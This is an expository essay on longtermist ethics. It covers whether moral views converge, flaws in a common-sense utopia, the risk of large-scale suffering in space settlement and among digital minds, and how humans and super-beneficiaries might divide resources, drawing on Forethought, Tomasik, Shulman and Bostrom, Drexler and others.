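People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this agreement is mostly about means. Health and money help with almost any goal, so people want them even if their final goals are far apart. The agreement is likely to weaken once everyone has plenty of both and technology lets people pursue their final goals much more precisely.

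One doctor might think that a life goes well if it is pleasant, and another that it goes well if the person gets what they want. Both would give a malaria patient the same drug. But if every disease had a cure and the doctors could design new minds from scratch, the first might aim for uniform bliss in a mind that hardly wants anything, while the second might create a mind with countless satisfied wishes and little positive feeling. Each further improvement by one doctor's standard may add nothing by the other's, or even make the life worse by it. Someone who thinks that wellbeing also requires knowledge, friendship and beauty could find both minds badly lacking.

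Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. If two people leave the same spot in directions ten degrees apart, they will be less than two metres apart after walking ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after walking a hundred miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so present agreement is weak evidence about where further reflection would lead.

Some of the agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups with galaxies of their own might have less reason to conform.

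### Flaws in a common-sense utopia

Forethought describes a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy and free people. They can choose from many groups and cultures, science advances without endangering the world, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Almost anyone, it seems, could accept this future. Forethought uses it to test what it calls "easygoing liberalism", the view that abundance and freedom are roughly enough for a mostly great future, meaning one at least half as good as the best feasible one.

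A total utilitarian will object that this utopia is far too small, although its inhabitants would have no reason to notice. Other objections depend on details that the description leaves open. Many religious people and conservatives would regret it if abundance eroded traditional or spiritual ways of life. An egalitarian might object if some inhabitants lived short natural lives while others enhanced themselves and lived for millennia. The society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs today. It might also own digital minds. Even if they enjoyed their work, this would be wrong if owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself. If switching off such a mind counts as death, the society could be causing an enormous number of deaths.

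The opposite policy often has critics too. If the first settlers to arrive can claim a star system, a few people may end up with almost everything. But if everyone gets an equal share and cannot easily trade it, much may go to people who have no use for it. Forethought concludes that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would consider great. Everyone could be content in a society with many of these flaws, so perhaps nobody would try to fix them. Some people will take that contentment as evidence that these are not flaws.

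A simple model shows how much several small flaws could matter. Suppose that the value of a future depends on ten factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1, and that a future scores 0.9 on every one. If its value is the average of the factors, it is 0.9. If its value is their product, it is

V = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If a future's value is the product of its scores on ten factors, a future that scores 0.9 on every factor loses about 65% of the possible value. To reach 0.9 overall, it would need to score about 0.99 on every factor. A future that scores 1 on nine factors and 0 on the tenth also averages 0.9, but its overall value is 0.

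In Forethought's own version, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, half of all futures score less than 0.01, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. Forethought compares this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain, which can take away most of their wellbeing.

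Multiplying the factors makes sense if each is worth little without the others, as freedom might be to someone in constant agony. It makes less sense for parts of a future that are good on their own, since a dull galaxy doesn't make a happy one far away any worse. Forethought also assumes that the factors are statistically independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. This would make excellent futures more common than the model implies.

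### Whether reflection would bring people together

People might still come to agree if they had enough time to think. Forethought asks whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. If so, even a global dictator might eventually create a mostly great future.

History gives some reason for optimism. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women, and most non-democracies now claim to be democracies. The World Values Survey, which Forethought cites, finds that as countries industrialise and then move to knowledge-based economies, people tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression. But countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024)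 compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values related to tolerance and self-expression had diverged, most sharply between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Such surveys ask about religion, divorce, obedience in children and similar topics, so they are only indirect evidence about the futures people want.

Forethought gives several reasons not to rely on past progress. People whose values come from the modern world will tend to think that history has been moving in the right direction. The trend may also be partly luck, since modern values might be much more authoritarian if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Some changes count as progress on one view and decline on another. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people, which a total utilitarian might consider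 a great improvement. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals a year.

Much of the progress on slavery and civil rights also happened because the victims protested, organised and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do this, and neither can people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them. Designers could make digital minds that never complain.

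Better reasoning would remove some disagreements. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an essay on the deep future, argues that experience resolves some disputes, because people who pay attention abandon policies that fail. But two people can agree on all the facts and still want different things. The essay's example is someone who thinks life's joys outweigh its sorrows and someone who wants an empty universe because it contains no suffering. Both positions may be consistent, and there may be no argument that would convert either person to the other's.

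Advice from superhuman AI might not help, because people may not want to follow it. Forethought gives the example of someone who buys their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that few people would want to live by them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and reflect in different ways to reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

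A more hopeful argument is that rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and turn to helping others. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Future people may be much richer, but they will also have more personal uses for money, such as making thousands of blissful copies of themselves or collecting galaxies.

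### Would other people's ideals seem alien?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this worry further in *An even deeper atheism*. A familiar fear about AI is that a very powerful system with slightly wrong goals would create a future worthless to humans. The standard example is a "paperclipper", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Carlsmith asks whether most humans would be paperclippers to each other if they had that much power.

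The reasoning is that a slightly wrong standard can work well among ordinary options, because the options that score well usually also have what really matters. Someone who searches a vast range of possibilities for the highest score may find one that has none of what matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, gives the example of a future that has lost the value of boredom and repeats one highly optimised experience forever. He thinks such a future would have almost no value. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be happy with it. He also imagines utilitarians splitting into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Each group would fill the universe with its own kind of pleasure and see little value in the others'.

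If small differences matter that much, it is hard to trust anyone, even yourself after reading a book that slightly changed your values. Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He says the argument for it is not conclusive, because it needs a better account of when the two standards diverge, and he thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he also considers the claim that most humans would converge on similar values a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended.

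In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader objected that the same reasoning would make ordinary population growth a threat, since every new person has different values. More people can mean more trade and invention, which leaves everyone better off. Another reader replied that Carlsmith is writing about someone who takes over the universe and remakes it, while ordinary people share many concerns and care about each other. Both points seem right. Carlsmith's question is a good reason not to give one person's ideal the whole universe, but it is much weaker evidence that people with different ideals cannot share the universe.

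### An estimate of what a surviving future would achieve

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, including those about trade between people with different values, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

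The 7% estimate is one philosopher's considered judgement, not the result of a model or survey. It is also an average over possible futures, so it could mean that humanity is certain to achieve 7% of the best feasible value, or that it has a 7% chance of achieving all of it and will otherwise achieve nothing. The answer also depends on the moral view. In an example with made-up scores, Forethought gives common-sense utopia 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one.

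In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that such percentages can make a wonderful future sound barren. The joy and freedom in a common-sense utopia would be just as real even if a vastly larger future were possible. One reader in the thread asks why anyone should aim for a near-best future if they will probably miss it. The reader, who sees a parallel with Gaus, would rather look for improvements that are easier to reach and likely to last. That approach also suits a compromise, since people can agree that a change is an improvement without agreeing on the best possible future.

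### Which conflicts produce harms

Most of these conflicts cause shortfalls. The product model can represent only shortfalls, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number. The table sorts the main conflicts by how the person who loses out would compare the result with an empty universe.

| What happens | Who objects | Shortfall or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays in the Solar System | Total utilitarian | Shortfall |
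| Minds have bliss but little else | Someone who values knowledge and friendship | Shortfall, unless they think such lives are bad |
| Nearly everyone is a copy of the same happy person | Someone who values variety | Shortfall |
| People own digital minds that enjoy serving them | Someone who thinks such ownership is wrong | Harm if the wrong outweighs the good in those lives, otherwise a shortfall |
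| Society tolerates some extreme suffering to protect people's freedom | Someone with a strong suffering-focused view | Harm |
| Settlers dismantle most lifeless planets | Preservationist | Harm |
| Most minds have happy but very short lives | Someone with a critical-level view | Possibly a harm |

The preservationist's case is unusual because a universe without life, with all its worlds untouched, is close to their ideal. Almost any large settlement therefore makes things worse by their standards.

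The last row comes from a theory in population ethics on which a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. Suppose this level is 10 and a digital mind has a pleasant life worth 2 before its owner switches it off. Each such mind lowers the value of the world by 8, although it never suffers. On this view, a trillion of them would make the future much worse than an empty universe, while a total utilitarian would count each one as a gain of 2.

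## Estimating how much suffering a prosperous future would contain

A future may contain a great deal of extreme suffering even if nearly everyone who builds it would rather it didn't. A compromise utopia is conceivable, but whether it is realistic depends on how much of this suffering the future would contain.

### Omelas and space settlement

Ursula Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a beautiful, joyful city that keeps one child locked in a closet. The child is starving and covered in sores, and sometimes promises to be good. Under a bargain that the story never explains, a single kind word to the child would end the city's happiness. The citizens learn about the child in adolescence. Most get over the shock, but a few leave the city for good. As Case points out in *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*, those who leave could have freed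 the child instead, so they may be as complicit as those who stay.

In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik argues that anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist ought to reconsider their support for settling space. He thinks even people who would accept Omelas should have doubts, because he expects an interstellar civilisation to have a far higher ratio of suffering to happiness than Omelas, where one child suffers for a whole city. More computing power means more capacity to create suffering, and he sees a nontrivial chance that the suffering would exceed the happiness.

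If Omelas has 100,000 inhabitants, one life in 100,000 is terrible. In the sixty-billion-year future described at the start, the share is one in a billion, which is ten thousand times smaller. By that measure the settlers do much better than Omelas, although they have vastly more victims. Tomasik's comparison therefore depends on a forecast that real settlers would do far worse than these imaginary ones.

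Present conditions offer some support for that forecast. Vinding (2022), in *Far From Omelas*, judges today's world far worse than Le Guin's city, citing the millions of children who die each year from preventable causes and the countless animals that starve or fall to predators and parasites. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, count three or four farmed land animals for every human and think most farmed animals probably have lives not worth living. If so, more than half of all humans and farmed animals may be worse off than if they had never existed. But an advanced civilisation might have no use for farmed animals, so their share today is a poor guide to the distant future.

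### Could a civilisation guarantee a minimum standard of life?

One reply to Tomasik is that a well-governed civilisation could guarantee a decent life to every being it creates. Tomasik accepts that, in theory, it could eliminate all the suffering within its reach. But he thinks the risk of massive suffering in space is as impossible to remove as the child's suffering in Omelas, whose citizens don't want it either but can't have their paradise without it.

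This comparison seems too strong. The happiness of Omelas depends on the child's misery, so no reform could end the misery and keep the happiness. No known law of nature makes a happy galaxy depend on a miserable one. A guarantee would take resources and might fail, but people can reduce both the resources it needs and the chance of failure.

Distance would make the guarantee harder to enforce. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, reports an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together only if a message takes no more than about three months to cross its territory and an army no more than about six. A government on Earth could meet this standard on Mars but not at the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. Someone there who called for help would wait more than eight years for a reply. The settlers would therefore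 need to have the guarantee built into their own laws or the machines that run their minds.

The amount of suffering such a guarantee would have to prevent depends on where the suffering comes from. It could be a by-product of useful activity, the result of cruelty or conflict, or part of the ecosystems that settlers take with them.

### Suffering as a by-product

People often cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing something else. Gottlieb gives factory farming as an example, since most people who buy cheap meat take no pleasure in what happens to the animals. If another technology could produce the same meat at the same price without the suffering, most would presumably choose it.

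The equivalent in space would be what Brauner and Grosse-Holz call sentient "tools". Powerful agents might create robots with feelings to do their work, or simulate minds for research and entertainment. These beings could vastly outnumber the agents they serve. If the agents didn't care about them, their welfare would depend on chance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that evolution made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, but say it is unclear what the default would be for a designed mind.

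The most direct way to prevent this is to build tools that feel nothing. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues for AI that is provably not conscious. Today's AI may already feel nothing, but no one can show this, because there are hundreds of proposed theories of consciousness and no consensus on any of them. A proof based on one theory may also mean little to people who hold another. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a way to combine many perspectives, giving more weight to those that experts find more plausible. On some of these perspectives, there is already evidence that large language models are conscious.

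Another possibility is to build minds that can feel but do not need pain. The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with "gradients of bliss". A person redesigned this way would still pull their hand out of a fire, but the motive would be feeling less wonderful than usual rather than pain. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik asks why evolution uses both pleasure and pain to motivate animals, and remains very confused about the answer. Until that question is answered, it is hard to know whether the minds Pearce proposes would work. Even if they would, Tomasik doubts that our "robot descendants" would care enough to build them.

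The amount of this kind of suffering depends largely on whether minds can work as well without pain. If they can, a little concern from their makers could be enough to make it rare. But if pain turns out to be a cheap and effective way to train a mind, owners who avoid it will be at a disadvantage to competitors who don't.

### Cruelty and conflict

Far fewer people want suffering for its own sake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future agents might want with what we would want after careful reflection. The agents' preferences could be parallel to ours, meaning they agree with us; orthogonal, meaning they care about things that leave us indifferent; or anti-parallel, meaning they value exactly what we think is bad. Because there are so many possible goals, values drifting at random would be much more likely to become irrelevant to ours than exactly opposite to them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz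 acknowledge that sadism, hatred and revenge exist, but argue that most of what people want for others is positive.

People can cause harm deliberately without having anti-parallel values. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) lists safaris, war games, scientific experiments, revenge, justice and religion as possible motives, along with "pure sadism". Most of these are ordinary human interests. Someone who runs a realistic war game may wish the soldiers no harm but still want their fear to be real. Rivals might also threaten to torture minds that the other side cares about, and sometimes carry out the threat.

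A very small number of cruel people could do enormous harm. By Bostrom's figures, a computer powered by one star could run about 10²⁵ human minds at once. Suppose that just one owner uses a star to torture as many people as possible. Even if life around the other 10²² or so stars in reach were perfect, there would be about a hundred trillion victims at any moment for every human who has ever lived. Making cruelty rare at this scale would probably require limits on how many minds anyone can run without others being able to check on them.

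### Nature on new worlds

Settlers might also take wild animals with them, to make planets habitable or because they love wilderness. Many small animals produce huge numbers of young, most of which die a painful death soon after birth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the average welfare of wild animals very unclear but potentially negative. They estimate that there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human.

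Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a civilisation like ours spreading into space. The expected value of this future is positive if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human has about a million times as many neurons as an insect with 100,000, so one human counts as much as about a million such insects under the first rule, but only about a thousand under the second. Nobody knows which rule is better, or whether either is right, and they warn that changing other assumptions could reverse the result again.

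Wild animal suffering looks like the easiest kind to prevent, because a spacefaring civilisation would have little practical need for wild animals. Digital minds don't need an ecosystem, and biological humans could live in habitats with plants and very few animals. Those who want to see nature could visit simulations in which the animals have no feelings. But somebody would have to insist on these alternatives, possibly against the wishes of people who see the spread of life as good. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling a million planets with wildlife would add, in expectation, a thousand Earths' worth of wild animals.

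### Whether good intentions would win

Some optimists expect most of the future's value to come from people who deliberately try to make it good. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, thinks altruists would create most of the value even if they had only 1% of the resources, and he expects them to control much more than that.

Christiano thinks competition will favour patience, whereas many people fear it will gradually strip away kindness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. In the past, selection worked differently because animals can't plan far ahead and parents can't reliably pass on their values. If people learn to choose the values of their successors, those who care most about the long term should gain influence, much as patient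 investors end up richer than impatient ones. Christiano believes people's long-term preferences are mostly altruistic.

But a fanatical movement that wants to impose its creed on every galaxy forever cares about the far future as much as any altruist does. If altruists outnumbered the movement a hundred to one but it grew 5% faster each generation, it would catch up after about 95 generations. Christiano also concedes that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thinks the chance that people will handle this well is more than 50% but less than 90%.

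Christiano guesses that a future shaped by bargaining among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. We can infer little from this estimate of the shortfall about how many beings would be in agony, which is what someone with a suffering-focused view most needs to know.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most, but not an overwhelming majority, of the views on which total welfare matters. They think it would be negative only on views with a fairly strong focus on preventing bad things. They give little weight to the possibility that wiser descendants would call off settlement if it looked likely to go badly, because the worst futures are probably those in which indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and such agents would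 not call it off. They add that if humans don't settle space, aliens or another species that evolves on Earth might settle the same galaxies and treat the beings there worse.

Anthis is more pessimistic. Humanity's moral progress has mostly benefited a narrow range of beings, and the future could be full of small, strange minds with no political power and nothing to offer in trade. Suffering may also be simpler to produce than a good life, which needs many things to go right. Anthis scored each argument for and against a positive expected value, then combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time and weakly positive 30% of the time. These figures show how much the answer varies with the method and the scores. They are not probabilities that the future will go badly, and Anthis suggests treating all such estimates with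 strong skepticism.

The optimists have a good case that a prosperous future would contain little cruelty, since few people want others to suffer and many would try to stop those who do. Their case is weaker for suffering that occurs as a by-product, which requires only indifference. Anthis notes that the suffering of farmed and wild animals, two of the largest sources today, is arguably unintentional.

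### Does pain cost less than pleasure?

Counting lives could be misleading if some minds feel far more than others. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers that do nothing except produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and calls them "hedonium". "Dolorium" would do the same for pain. If such hardware produced a million times as much feeling per joule as ordinary minds do, then a millionth of a civilisation's energy would matter as much to a hedonistic utilitarian as all the rest. The value of the whole future would be roughly

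V = Hh − Dd,

where h and d are the amounts of energy spent on hedonium and dolorium, and H and D are the pleasure and pain that each produces per joule.

Shulman assumes by default that H and D are equal. If they are, a civilisation needs to devote only moderately more resources to hedonium than to dolorium for the total to be clearly positive, and even quite weak benevolence might achieve this. If dolorium is a hundred times as efficient, the civilisation would have to devote a hundred times as many resources to hedonium as to dolorium for the total to reach zero.

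Pain seems stronger than pleasure in human experience, but Shulman thinks this is because of evolution. An animal that suffers a deadly injury loses all its future offspring, while a single act of sex gains it very little by comparison, so it makes sense for the injury to feel worse than the sex feels good. A designer who set pleasure to its maximum would have no reason to keep this imbalance.

In the comments, a reader, Gwern, objected that horrific pain is easy to cause, whereas pleasure is hard to produce. There are also far more ways for a body to be dead than healthy, so perhaps good mental states are rarer and harder to maintain than bad ones. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because this helped animals survive, and that artificial minds need not work the same way. Another reader pointed out that hedonium and dolorium may tend to appear together, because if a powerful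 group wants to create bliss, its rivals can extort resources from it by threatening to create agony.

Knutsson accepts that designers could make beings with more intense pleasure and pain than humans can feel, but disputes Shulman's claims about efficiency and symmetry. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which pleasure is mainly relief from needs and desires. On this view, no state is better than perfect contentment, so it makes little sense to ask whether the best pleasure is as intense as the worst suffering. Shulman's symmetry is a reasonable starting guess for someone who thinks pleasure and pain are comparable quantities, but there is very little evidence to test it, because nobody has built hedonium or dolorium and animals are the only minds whose feelings we know much about. People who accept the symmetry can still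 give pain more moral weight than pleasure.

### What experts expect for digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the most detailed forecast of how digital minds would fare. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including 18 who study digital minds, 18 who work on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, rising to 50% by 2050.

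For the question about welfare, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They considered only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, and rated the combined welfare of all such minds ten years after the first one appeared. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The 52 who answered gave a median rating of 5 and a mean of 4.4, and about 20% expected a negative total.

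Hopeful participants thought designers might deliberately make digital minds happy, or that training might lead these minds to enjoy doing their tasks well. Happy minds might also be more productive and easier to sell, and some minds could modify themselves to escape bad experiences. Others feared companies would optimise for usefulness and obedience and neglect welfare, or that users would abuse minds they did not believe could feel anything. Some worried that training itself would be painful. Participants generally expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can feel, which would make neglect more likely.

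Participants disagreed sharply about what share of these minds people would create on purpose. The median estimate was 37%, but many participants put it near zero and many others near 100%. The share matters because nobody would have designed the accidental minds to be happy. Most participants also doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years. Something like hedonium or dolorium therefore looks unlikely in the first decade, but this is little evidence about later centuries.

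Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Their question was also about total welfare, which can be positive even if a large number of lives are terrible. The median participant expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. If that happened and 1% of that capacity belonged to minds in agony, it would be equivalent to ten million people being tortured.

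More recent work has not settled the disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes neglect of AI welfare among the risks it covers. One participant thought current systems very probably have no welfare, while another ranked its neglect among the three most worrying risks.

### How far the evidence narrows the range

A future that is certain to contain a few terrible lives can have the same expected amount of suffering as one with a small chance of containing a great many. The table uses made-up numbers to show how that small chance can account for most of the expected suffering. The total number of lives is the same in every case.

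| What happens | Chance | Share of lives that are terrible | Contribution to the expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum standard holds almost everywhere | 90% | One in a billion | 0.00000009% |
| Many places neglect it | 9% | One in a thousand | 0.009% |
| Indifferent agents control most resources | 1% | Half | 0.5% |

The expected share of terrible lives is about 0.51%, and roughly 98% of that comes from the last row. On a linear view, this gamble is better than an empty universe if one terrible life cancels out 100 happy ones, but worse if it cancels out 1,000. The most likely outcome is very good at either exchange rate.

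If the chance of the last row were 60% instead of 1%, the expected share would be about 30%. The gamble would then be worse than nothing even for someone who thinks a terrible life cancels out only three happy ones, which is close to the average answer in the surveys by Caviola and colleagues. On present evidence, we cannot reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, and we probably cannot rule out much higher ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that such forecasts extrapolate from about 200 years of industrial history to hundreds of millions of years or more.

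Some narrower claims have better support. Nothing known about physics or biology implies that a prosperous civilisation must contain a large amount of suffering, and most people would prefer to avoid it if that took little sacrifice. So a future in which terrible lives are extremely rare seems possible, though nobody has shown that it is likely. A future with no terrible lives is much harder to count on, because even a failure rate of one in a trillion would leave 10³³ of them among 10⁴⁵ lives.

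Gottlieb argues that a greater total of suffering is not in itself a catastrophe, because almost every life contains some suffering and a larger population will contain more. He would call a future catastrophic only if lives were, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. This test fits a linear view, but someone with a lexical view would still regard 10³³ victims as a catastrophe.

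People with either view have reason to try to prevent the worst outcome, shown in the last row of the table. Halving its probability would cut the expected total almost in half, while making terrible lives ten times rarer in the best outcome would hardly change that total.

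## Giving incompatible ideals separate places and resources

The simplest compromise between people who want incompatible futures is to divide the universe. Each group gets some of the space, matter and energy and builds its own ideal there. How well this works depends on how many resources each ideal requires and whether each group minds what the others do.

### Sharing with super-beneficiaries

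*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses a possible conflict between humans and "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" in 1974 that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Someone who cared only about total wellbeing would have to give the monster everything. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make it a practical problem.

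They describe nine ways in which digital minds might do better than humans. Several involve getting more life from the same resources. Computers might run a mind thousands or even millions of times faster than a brain, so it would experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Digital minds would not need houses or suffer from disease. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

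Other routes depend on what wellbeing is. If it is pleasure, designers could remove the boredom that dulls human pleasures. If it is getting what you want, they could create a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. If it includes friendship and achievement, digital minds might sustain more friendships and pursue longer projects than any human could. The size of a mind might matter too, since it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. With so many routes, Shulman and Bostrom expect at least one to work, provided that digital minds can have wellbeing at all.

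People who reject utilitarianism would face the conflict too. If a government paid everyone the same basic income, including digital minds that can copy themselves quickly, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If each mind also had a vote, the digital majority could rewrite the property laws.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They argue that a total utilitarian would consider C about 99.99% as good as B, while from an ordinary human perspective C might be at least 90% as good as A.

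If these figures are right, C is much better for both sides than even odds of A or B, which would give each side only about half of what it wants on average. People who favour A should turn down C only if they are more than 90% sure of getting their way, and total utilitarians only if they are more than 99.99% sure.

### Is a ten-thousandth enough?

The 90% figure depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to humans. Shulman and Bostrom support it by pointing out that digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer. A simple model shows how much richer the world would have to be for the figure to hold.

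Suppose that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, counting from today's level. If total resources grow to R times today's, humans who own everything gain log₁₀ R units of value. With a ten-thousandth of the total they gain four units fewer, so the fraction they achieve is

(log₁₀ R − 4) / log₁₀ R.

This comes to 80% if R is 10²⁰ and 90% if R is 10⁴⁰. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, so capturing all of the Sun's power would give humans with a ten-thousandth share about 70% of the maximum. Capturing the power of 10²² such stars would make R about 10³⁵ and the fraction about 89%. So on this model, Shulman and Bostrom's figure is slightly too high for the whole reachable universe and clearly too high for the Solar System. More efficient technology would raise the calculated percentages a little.

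The baseline also matters, because the formula gives today's world a value of zero. Measured from an empty universe instead, the 89% becomes 91% for someone who thinks today's world is better than an empty one by the value of ten tenfold increases in wealth, and 84% for someone who thinks it is worse by the same amount.

Much less growth is enough if human value has a ceiling. Suppose that a thousand times today's resources would get humanity halfway to that ceiling, on the curve x/(x + c) used earlier. Humans would then need 9,000 times today's resources to get 90% of the way. With a ten-thousandth share, they would have this much once total resources had grown 90-million-fold, and the Sun alone could supply 200,000 times that total. But for someone who wants as many happy humans as possible, without limit, policy C is only a ten-thousandth as good as policy A, however rich the world becomes.

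Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% is only an example. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks whether any moral theory based on wellbeing would recommend giving humans a share at all. If the resources for one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much wellbeing, then replacing the human makes the world better on almost every standard theory, including those that give priority to the worst off. Repeating this replacement enough times would leave no humans.

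Hong proposes giving priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. If a group's contribution to the value of the world is the square root of its total wellbeing, the best human share is about 0.1% when super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient as humans, and 0.01% when they are ten thousand times as efficient. If the contribution is the logarithm of total wellbeing, the best split is about half each. The choice of curve therefore changes the human share by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and it is hard to see what would justify one over the other. The theory also needs a rule for what counts as a group. A compromise can avoid these problems. Total utilitarians may agree to a human share because other people want it, even if their own theory would give humans nothing.

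### Why expected abundance might weaken greed

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) that people who expect enormous growth have less reason to fight over shares. He imagines two parties who each hold half of everything and expect the total to grow, and asks whether one of them should try to take 90%.

| | Total grows 1.5-fold | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
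| Each party's holdings after an equal split | 1.5 times today's | 1,000 times today's |
| Holdings of a party that takes 90% | 2.7 times today's | 1,800 times today's |
| Holdings of the party left with 10% | 0.3 times today's | 200 times today's |
| Risk of failure at which trying for 90% stops being worthwhile | 59% | 8% |

With modest growth, a party that loses the struggle ends up much poorer than it is today. With thousandfold growth, even the loser becomes 200 times richer. The last row adds a calculation to Drexler's example. It uses his assumption that value rises with the logarithm of resources, and also assumes that a failed attempt leaves a party with what it has today. In the thousandfold case, an 8% risk of failure is enough to make an equal split the better choice. An even smaller risk would deter a party from a war that could destroy everything.

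On a logarithmic scale, taking 90% instead of half is worth the same in both columns, because it multiplies the winner's holdings by 1.8 in each. Abundance therefore discourages fighting only by giving each party more to lose. A later article with the same title, AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that abundance would also shrink the motive to take more. Most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million, although a logarithmic scale values both equally.

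Drexler calls the outcomes in which every party gains enormously "Paretotopia". He imagines billionaires remaining the richest and building starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. Some people would still resent being at the bottom, and the article concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. The parties also have to anticipate the growth and agree on how to divide all of it at once. If they expected a few percent a year and renegotiated each time, they would always be closer to the first column. And a party that accepts 10% needs to know that the other won't use its 90% to attack. Drexler thinks purely defensive technology could provide this security, but the article leaves the details for further work.

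The argument is much weaker for someone with a linear view. For them, the risk of failure needed to make a grab unattractive falls only from 71% to 44% between the two columns, and further growth barely lowers it. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy minds will still want the other half, however large their own half is, while someone who wants a comfortable life can be satisfied with abundance.

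### One galaxy and all the others

Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest a division that takes advantage of this difference. People with common-sense values would turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians would settle every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get almost everything it wants. The total utilitarians would give up one galaxy out of about 20 billion. Under Policy C, they would give up a ten-thousandth of the reachable universe, or about two million galaxies.

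A human-centred person may also value Earth and its surroundings much more than a distant galaxy, while a total utilitarian doesn't mind where happy people live. Other differences could allow similar exchanges. Some groups may want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their stars, while others may want beautiful regions left alone. Some may want resources soon, to benefit people now alive, and others may be happy to wait. A group that tolerates risk could accept galaxies that aliens might already have settled.

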